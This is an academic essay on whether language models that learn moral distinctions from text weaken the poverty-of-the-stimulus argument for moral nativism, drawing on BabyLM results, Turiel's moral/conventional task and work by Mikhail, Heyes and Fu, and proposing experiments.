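Base models learn about morality from far more language than any child encounters. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) estimates that an English-speaking child receives roughly 100 million words by about age 12. At a steady rate, that is some 30 million words by age four, when most children already pass Turiel's task. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It describes the gap between children and ordinary models as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures imply a factor of 150,000 for Llama 3, which is more than five orders of magnitude. The true factor is somewhat lower because a token is usually a little shorter than a word.

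OLMo-2 1B separated "betrayed" from "greeted" early in training, after 2 billion tokens, but that is already about fifty times what a four-year-old has heard. The model may have needed fewer, because no copy was saved between the start of training and that point.

The implications of such comparisons for innateness depend on whether a model could learn the same things from only as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, makes this testable by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or to 10 million in a smaller division. These amounts of text are realistic for a child, but the content is not. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that only 5% of the original corpus is speech addressed to children, and about 40% comes from sources meant or suitable for them. The rest includes Wikipedia and film subtitles for general audiences. The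 organisers had little choice, since fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children exist.

In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) entered two models, Bebeshka and Zlata, in the BabyLM challenge and also tested them on the five moral tasks in ETHICS. These tasks include deciding whether an excuse is reasonable or whether a trait fits a character. Both models were trained on the challenge's 10-million-word corpus, about as many words as a child hears in fifteen months, and went through it ten times.

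| Task | Bebeshka | Zlata | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 64.6% | 50.7% | 56.7% | 15.2% |
| Duties and excuses | 71.4% | 49.6% | 60.3% | 15.9% |
| Virtues | 74.1% | 72.0% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Pleasantness | 69.0% | 50.3% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
| Everyday morality | not tested | 53.3% | 90.4% | 73.3% |

Bebeshka's apparent lead over much larger models on three tasks is doubtful. GPT-3's reported 15% can't be its score on ordinary two-way questions, where guessing gives 50%. The figures for the two larger models come from the original ETHICS paper and probably reflect a stricter rule, which gives credit only when a model answers a whole group of related items correctly.

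Proskurina and colleagues also fine-tuned Bebeshka on labelled examples from each task, so its scores partly reflect moral training that was not in the child-sized corpus. One could measure the corpus's contribution by fine-tuning an untrained copy of the same network on the same examples and comparing the scores.

Zlata is better suited to the comparison with children, because it got only 15 examples in its prompt and no moral fine-tuning. It scored about 50% on four of the five tasks, which is what guessing would give. It did better on the task about virtues, but if most of the traits offered don't fit the character, a model could do well there by nearly always answering no.

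That doesn't show that 10 million words contain too little moral information, because Zlata has only 66 million parameters. A model that small may be unable to learn a task from examples in a prompt, regardless of what it has learned about right and wrong. Models of this type do much better on tests that don't require learning from a prompt. On BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model finds a correct sentence more probable than a faulty one, guessing also gives 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists scores of 71% to 80% for models trained on 10 million words and 77% to 86% for those trained on 100 million. It also finds that making the corpus more like a child's experience has little effect on these scores.

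Nobody seems to have published a moral test of a child-sized model since Bebeshka and Zlata. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes the BabyLM competition's standard tests, which cover grammar, knowledge of the world and the age at which children learn particular words. In later BabyLM work, *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) comes closest to comparing models with children's social judgment. It adapts a child study about the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

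Such a test could copy the format of the grammar tests. After a sentence in which the teacher says that pushing is allowed, the experimenter would check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "But it was still mean to push Ben" than to "So it was fine to push Ben". The experimenter would then repeat the comparison with a story about chewing gum, replacing "mean" with "naughty" if necessary, and look at the difference between the two stories, since the model may favour one continuation for reasons unrelated to morality. Testing copies of the model saved after 10, 30 and 100 million words of training would show whether the difference appears within the amount of language that a four-year-old has heard.

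## Whether learning from text counts against an innate moral sense

A child-sized model that passed such a test would matter mainly because of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for moral nativism. According to this argument, children know more about right and wrong than their experience could have taught them, so some of that knowledge must be inborn. A model that began without moral principles and learned the same things from the same amount of language would be a counterexample. Nobody seems to have built one yet, and those who draw conclusions about innateness from language models have relied on models trained on far more language than any child hears.

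### What parents never say

Noam Chomsky made the argument famous in linguistics. He held that children master rules of grammar for which they hear too little evidence, so they must have inborn knowledge to guide them. *Origins of Moral Psychology*, a page of lecture notes, gives the general form of such arguments. The reconstruction below uses Turiel's distinction as the thing the child has supposedly learned.

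1. By about the age of four, children judge that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, and that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only if she doesn't.
2. To learn this from experience alone, they would need certain crucial evidence, such as hearing that permission does not excuse hitting.
3. They do not get this evidence.
4. So they do not learn the distinction from experience alone.
5. Whatever children acquire, they acquire either from experience alone or with inborn help.
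6. So they acquire the distinction with inborn help.

At first sight, children seem to lack the evidence they would need to learn that hitting is a different kind of wrong from eating with their fingers. Parents say "stop that" in both cases and may send the child from the table for either. Hardly anyone explains that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. But even if children need some inborn help to learn the difference, that help need not be a moral principle. A baby who simply finds crying unpleasant already has some inborn help in learning that hitting is a special kind of wrong.

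Susan Dwyer, who introduced Turiel's work to philosophers in 1999, argued more cautiously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she presented her universal moral grammar as the best explanation of Turiel's findings. Such an argument fails if there is a better explanation, so any good account of how children could learn the distinction could challenge it.

John Mikhail believes critics underestimate how much children have to learn. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he responds to Chandra Sripada, who he thinks wrongly assumes that children only have to pick up simple commands such as "share your toys". Mikhail argues that even young children's judgments have much in common with a developed legal code, including abstract ideas about crime, contract and agency that nobody has taught them.

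In the trolley problem, most people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not throw a man in front of it to save the five. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail explains these answers with two legal rules that people follow unconsciously. One forbids intentional battery, roughly deliberate harmful contact with someone's body. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes allows harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good but not as the means to it. Few parents explain this principle to preschoolers. Mikhail says the evidence modestly supports an inborn moral faculty but is not conclusive.

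The biologist Marc Hauser suggested that people inherit a tendency to develop particular rules, such as a ban on sex with a sibling. In *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), he, Dwyer and Bryce Huebner write that anyone who compares morality with grammar has to describe the rules behind adult judgment, explain how children acquire them, and analyze which parts are unique to humans and which are unique to morality.

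It is hard to show that any part is unique to morality. In 2014 Royzman, Landy and Goodwin gave adults a short test of whether they think past their first intuition. Those who scored lower were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would not be OK even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Recognising that a custom could change seems to require a general ability to imagine things being different. If so, at least half of Turiel's pattern may depend as much on this ability as on anything moral.

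It is also hard to show that evidence is missing from children's experience. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz wrote in 2002 that the argument about grammar "still awaits even a single good supporting example", and the lecture notes list only one since then. Linguists can search transcripts of speech to children for a particular type of sentence, but the evidence that hitting is a special kind of wrong might be a sentence, a tone of voice or a look at the victim's face, and no transcript would record all of these.

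### How children might learn it anyway

Kim Sterelny accepts that moral thinking develops reliably in children and is probably an adaptation, but argues in *Moral Nativism* that adults support this development by organising the environment in which children learn, and that no persuasive poverty-of-the-stimulus argument applies to morality. Morality and grammar do seem to differ here, since parents let a lot of bad grammar pass, but few ignore a child who hits, and many tell the child to look at how upset the other child is. If Sterelny is right, evolution may have given us morality partly by making us good at teaching and learning it.

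A child might also learn a great deal from evidence that seems limited. Shaun Nichols once used Turiel's findings to argue that parts of morality are innate, but in 2021 he proposed that people acquire moral rules through general rational learning. Fu's doctoral thesis, *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* (2023), examines this proposal, which relies on Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner compares possible rules and becomes more confident in those that make its observations most probable.

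An invented example shows how such a learner could do without the supposedly crucial evidence. Suppose a child is considering two rules, "no hitting unless the teacher allows it" and "no hitting, whatever the teacher says". If the first rule were correct, the child would expect the teacher to allow hitting on, say, one in ten of the occasions when somebody wants to hit. The probability of seeing 30 such occasions without any permission would then be 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. Under the second rule the probability is 1. The 30 occasions therefore favour the absolute rule by about 24 to 1, even though nobody has stated it. For talking in class, a single "you may talk now" from the teacher rules out the absolute version.

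Children can't be relying only on how often each act is permitted. A school may never have allowed pyjamas, but young children still say that wearing them would be fine if it did. A learner who only counted permissions would treat wearing pyjamas the same as hitting. Children must have noticed a broader pattern, perhaps that rules about clothes differ between home, school and the swimming pool while rules about hurting people stay much the same. They could learn that from experience too, but only if they already group rules by whether breaking them hurts somebody. A nativist can say that this way of grouping is inborn, and a critic can answer that it requires only an interest in other people's distress.

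Fu agrees with Nichols that general learning produces moral knowledge but doubts that the learning is Bayesian. The experiments supporting the Bayesian account used morally neutral rules, such as one about wearing ribbons, in an invented community of "Hibbles" and "Glerks". Participants could easily tell the two groups apart, which made it easier to work out whom a rule covered. Fu also reports that five- and six-year-olds did not use statistical inference to learn rules that apply only to one group. If they can't do this at six, the same method is unlikely to explain what children know at four. However, children may have an ability that they use when someone is crying but not in an experiment about ribbons.

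In *Is morality a gadget?*, Heyes (2019) argues that moral psychologists are too quick to treat anything that appears early as inborn. For example, newborns cry when they hear crying, and many researchers regard this as inherited empathy. But newborns cry more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. Heyes thinks they have learned to connect the sound of their own crying with feeling distressed. If a baby can learn this within days, a four-year-old has had plenty of time to learn about hitting.

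Heyes also distinguishes learning *about* other people from learning *from* them. A child who sees that a push makes Ben cry has learned about Ben. A child who adopts her mother's view that pushing is wrong has learned from her mother, because she has acquired something her mother already knew. The mother doesn't have to teach it deliberately. Heyes says that adults "leak" their morality through emotional behaviour and through words they don't mean to use. A parent who gasps at a slap but sighs at pyjamas shows the child that the two are different, and a list of explicit moral lessons would not include this evidence.

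These replies make it plausible that children could learn the distinction, but none includes an example of a learner that started without moral principles and acquired the distinction. A language model might be such an example.

### The argument from language models

Two works come close to using a model in this way. After testing LaMDA on the twelve child experiments, Kosoy and colleagues suggested that people may discover the core of social and moral understanding through language. They contrasted language with physical exploration, so they weren't arguing directly against nativism.

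Fu put several moral questions to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. In one, a kindergarten teacher has a single sweet and can give it to one child or to five children in another room. The story resembles the trolley problem, but ChatGPT did not treat it as one and advised the teacher on how to be fair to all six. In another, the user admitted to plagiarism, and ChatGPT called it dishonest and suggested apologising and withdrawing the paper. Fu concluded that a learner can acquire moral norms without an inborn faculty specific to morality. The evidence is a handful of conversations with one chatbot. Fu asked no questions about permission and did not compare the answers with children's.

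Neither Kosoy and colleagues nor Fu lays out the reasoning step by step, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction. Its third premise is an addition that neither of them defends.

1. A language model shows the moral/conventional pattern.
2. Before its training, the model had no principles or mechanisms specific to morality.
3. Its training gave it no more moral information than a child's experience provides.
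4. So a learner without inborn moral principles can acquire the pattern from what a child experiences.

The argument needs the added premise because the nativist's claim is about the evidence children receive. Without that premise, the argument shows only that a learner can acquire the pattern from some body of evidence, however large, and a nativist can accept that.

### What the model has and what it started with

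Even if a model passed Turiel's whole interview, which no published study has shown, its answers might not reflect the moral knowledge the interview is meant to test. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, the philosopher Gabe Dupre points out that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments are about what people know, and that what people say is only evidence of this. A program that judged acts only by how serious they are would give the right answers about hitting and pyjamas. Its success would show that experience can teach a crude rule about seriousness, which nativists have never denied.

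Mikhail would add that examples like hitting and wearing pyjamas are too easy. But models do better than one might expect on the harder distinctions that interest him. Fränken and his colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 newly written stories, and both models judged harm less permissible as a means than as a side effect, just as people did. The models had presumably read a great deal about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, so this is no evidence about a learner who has to discover the principle unaided. It does show that training on text can give a program at least some of the structure that Mikhail thinks nobody teaches.

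The premise about the model's starting point is safer. Before training, the numbers inside a network are usually random, and no engineer has added a rule about harm. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, whose work Dupre summarises, warn that a network's design may still favour some hypotheses over others. This is a serious worry for grammar, because engineers designed attention to link words that are far apart, as many grammatical rules do. McCoy, Frank and Linzen tested whether several kinds of network have a built-in preference for the nested structure of human sentences and did not find one. For morality, it is hard to see what in the design could favour rules about hitting over rules about clothes.

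An experimenter could test whether a network is biased towards the human moral pattern by training two copies of it on stories from different invented worlds. In one world, harm is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but dress rules depend on the teacher. In the other, dress rules hold whatever the teacher says, but harm is wrong only if the teacher forbids it. If the copies learned the two patterns equally easily, the network would have no bias towards the human one. A nativist could then raise an objection that linguists have already made about grammar. Moro, Greco and Cappa argue that language models can learn languages no human child could, so their success reveals little about how children learn. Kallini and colleagues reply that models learn some unnatural languages less easily, such as those with reversed word order.

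Anyone who uses a language model to argue against nativism needs the model to have no inborn moral preferences but also to resemble a child, and nativists think children have such preferences. As Dupre notes for grammar, the way to resolve this conflict is to show that the human pattern is easier to learn for some general reason. For morality, rules about harm might be easier to learn than rules about clothes because they are more uniform across situations, and uniform rules are simpler to store.

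### Whether the model had better evidence

The premise about moral information is false for every large model in use. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) contrasts people, who learn language despite poor evidence, with models, which learn it because their evidence is rich. More text supplies rare sentences that a child might never hear, as well as more repetition.

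Suppose that one sentence in a million (an invented figure) says outright that permission does not excuse harm, as in "just following orders is no excuse". A four-year-old who has heard 30 million words, at six words a sentence, has heard 5 million sentences. Perhaps five of them would state the rule, so the child has almost none of the crucial evidence. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, at fifteen tokens a sentence, has read a trillion sentences, and a million of them would state the rule, enough to fill a shelf of books.

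The text used to train a large model includes codes of law, advice columns, moral philosophy, and probably Turiel's results and books about whether the moral sense is innate. Yu and colleagues note that earlier work suggests models can form moral abstractions "without explicit moral supervision". That phrase is accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody labelled the sentences as right or wrong for the model, since the text is full of people judging what is right and wrong.

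Chatbots also receive moral information from people who rate their answers. This tuning comes after the model's starting point, so it is a kind of experience rather than an inborn principle. Fu considers the tuning essential, because an early version of GPT-4 recognised that a request was violent but answered it anyway, while the tuned version refused. That comparison shows that tuning affected what the model did for users, but not that the early version was unaware that violence is wrong. Base models can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable acts without these ratings, so anyone making the argument from learnability should use base models.

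Linguists deal with the excess of evidence by running ablation experiments. They remove from the training text every sentence that would directly reveal a rule, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it still learns the rule. If it does, the removed sentences were not necessary. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) combines this method with training sets limited to the number of words a child might hear, and identifies 10 to 50 million words as the range that matters most and that researchers have explored least.

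A moral version would start from a child-sized corpus and remove every passage in which someone permits a harmful act and someone else still condemns it. The model would then have to learn without the evidence that nativists say children lack. But moral evidence is harder to remove than a grammatical construction. A filter could find "just following orders", but it would probably miss a fairy tale in which a cruel king lets his guards beat a servant and readers are clearly meant to side with the servant. If the model still learned to condemn harmful acts that someone had permitted, a nativist could always say that the filter had missed something.

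In other respects a child has better evidence than a text-only model. A child sees the victim's face, hears the parent's gasp and knows what it is like to be pushed, while the model has only descriptions of these things. Dupre cautions that this additional information doesn't necessarily make the child's task easier, because it only helps a learner who can use it and may otherwise be a distraction.

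Researchers have begun to train networks on what children see and hear. Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake used recordings from a camera that one child wore over about a year and a half. Their network learned to match words to pictures it had not seen before, about as well as CLIP, a model trained on far more data. Similar recordings could show how often a child sees one person hurt another, how adults respond, and whether they respond differently when somebody breaks a custom. That would directly test the nativist's claim about missing evidence, even without training a model on the recordings.

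### Text by authors with a moral sense

A nativist can also object that people wrote the text a model learns from. If people have an inborn moral sense, their novels, complaints and laws all express its judgments. A model that learns from this writing therefore still relies on the writers' inborn moral sense.

Colour is a helpful comparison. A model can learn from text that orange is more like red than like blue. Writers agree about this largely because they inherited similar eyes and brains, so the model's success doesn't show that people learn to see colours by reading.

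A person who has been blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is similar to red, even though the speakers know this from sight. So the objection that the text comes from people with an innate moral sense defends nativism, but not the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is about the evidence that reaches the individual child. Children grow up among the same people whose moral verdicts fill the text. If those verdicts contain enough information for a learner with no moral sense, it doesn't matter to the argument that the speakers have one.

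The objection leaves open whether a four-year-old is more like the sighted person or the blind one. Both could give the same correct answers about orange, but a test of whether they can sort colours that nobody has described to them would tell them apart. The moral equivalent would be evidence that children distinguish harm from custom before they have heard enough talk to learn the difference. Nativists hoped that experiments with infants would provide this evidence, but the best-known result has not held up well.

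An inborn moral sense could explain how the pattern got into human talk, but people may instead have worked it out over many generations, since groups that let anyone in charge authorize violence may have fared badly. Heyes gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Adults in West Africa teach children a long series of steps for making it safe, which no child could discover alone without being poisoned first. No one thinks this recipe is inborn, and moral rules could likewise have improved through cultural selection. If so, the text would contain the results of a long history and no inborn principle.

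### The imitation reply

Many people would raise a more basic objection, that a model only imitates. This is mostly wrong if it means that the model repeats sentences it has read, because models also judge new stories much as people do. A better version of the objection is that training made the model good at predicting what people write, which it could do without sharing their morality. An anthropologist in Bhubaneswar might learn to predict exactly which meals the townspeople would condemn a widow for eating, yet see nothing wrong with a widow eating fish. On this view, a language model has likewise learned a great deal about everyone's morality without adopting any of it.

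One piece of evidence for this view comes from *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), in which older models from the GPT-3 and OPT families were told to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and produced the moral biases associated with each group. A learner with one moral sense of its own might resist such an instruction, but we would expect a learner to follow it if it had learned which people say what. Kosoy and colleagues describe language models as a "cultural technology" that, like writing and print, gives people access to information other people have gathered. A library also contains the moral/conventional distinction, but its presence there isn't considered a finding about child development.

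If this is right, the first premise of the argument from learnability is ambiguous, because "having" the pattern can mean reproducing it, as the model does, or judging by it, as children do. Children may also cry, protest or fetch the teacher when somebody breaks a rule. Fu similarly objects that Nichols's experiments show that people can detect a rule, not that they adopt it. Fu also concedes that ChatGPT lacks the emotions and agency behind human moral judgment.

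Children imitate too. A three-year-old who says "we don't hit" may be repeating her nursery teacher word for word. According to the social learning account, morality normally begins this way, and the result is not inferior because of it. A child who learned from her aunt how to prepare cassava really can prepare it. The ability to play different parts also doesn't show that someone has no view of their own, since an actor can speak as a murderer and still be appalled by murder.

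The imitation reply also creates a problem for nativists who use it. Dwyer's case rests on what children say in Turiel's interview. If those answers are enough to show that a child knows the distinction between moral and conventional rules, there is some reason to think that a model giving the same answers to equally good questions knows it too. If they aren't enough, because real moral knowledge also requires caring about the victim, then the interview doesn't show that children have the knowledge they supposedly had too little evidence to learn.

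A nativist can correctly reply that we have other reasons to think children care about harm. But the nativist would then have to show that experience could not teach children to *care*, which is a different claim from the one about teachers and permission. It may even be a more promising claim, since a tendency to feel bad when others suffer could well be inborn, as Nichols has long held.

The imitation reply works against the claim that models and children have the same kind of moral understanding. It does much less to defend the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is about whether the information was available. If anything, a program's ability to learn the pattern by predicting other people's words supports the social learning account.

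The comparison also matters for Turiel's constructivism, because a text-only model has never seen or felt a push. If the model gives the same answers as a child, the child's answers alone can't show that she reasoned them out from experience. The criterion judgments fit constructivism, nativism and social learning about equally well, so psychologists would need other evidence to choose among them, such as recordings of what a child heard about a rule before she first applied it.

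### What follows for nativism

One could conclude that moral nativism is false, that one argument for it has become weaker, or that nothing follows. Fu comes closest to the first conclusion, writing that the performance of language models further refutes the idea of a psychological mechanism specific to morality. That goes too far. A robot can learn to walk by trial and error, but this does not show that a foal, which walks within hours of birth, learned in the same way. Heyes, who is critical of nativism, argues that computer models and laboratory experiments can show how people could learn morality. To find out how people do learn it, researchers also have to observe children in everyday life.

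Learning from text does have some bearing on innateness. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner separate two claims about grammar that people sometimes confuse. The stronger claim is that no learner could acquire grammar without inborn grammatical knowledge, however many examples it had. The weaker claim is that a child could not do so from the examples that children get. Language models are good evidence against the stronger claim but not against the weaker one, at least until someone repeats their success with a child's input.

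The same division applies to morality. Mikhail argued in 2008 that neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialization could explain the complexity of moral knowledge. Text prediction is now another known process. Through it, language models have learned to distinguish means from side effects, and kind lies from cruel ones, without anyone programming in those distinctions. It is therefore no longer safe to argue that moral knowledge must be inborn because it is too intricate for a general learner. A nativist can still argue that children get too little evidence to learn it, and present models hardly affect that argument because they learned from far more evidence than children get.

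The second conclusion is therefore the right one, and the case against nativism is limited. It would be considerably stronger if a base model trained on about 30 million words of realistic speech to children reproduced Turiel's pattern, especially on matched items such as the stolen biscuit and the clown costume. Even then, nativists could point out that the distinction is widespread among human societies, which an experiment on a single corpus does not address.

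If such a model failed, that would not show that the moral sense is innate either. The network might be too small, it might need visual input, such as faces, or it might learn everything slowly. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that young adults pass the LSAT, the American admission test for law schools, without having read the trillions of sentences that language models learn from. The example shows, as intended, how differently people and models learn, but nobody thinks people have an innate faculty for the LSAT. People evidently learn many things from less text than models need, so a model's need for more moral text is not a sign that morality in particular is innate.

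A model's failure would support nativism only if what the model lacked was an inborn moral principle. An experimenter could test this by training three copies of a network on the same child-sized corpus. The first would start with nothing built in, and the second with a tendency to treat rules about hurting people as a separate group. The third would start with an equally strong nonmoral tendency, such as treating rules about food as a separate group. If only the second copy learned that permission can make it acceptable to wear pyjamas but not to hit someone, this would suggest that an inborn moral tendency helps a learner that has only a child's evidence. If a fourth copy did just as well with only a built-in tendency to pay extra attention to words for pain and crying, the inborn help would not have to be moral.
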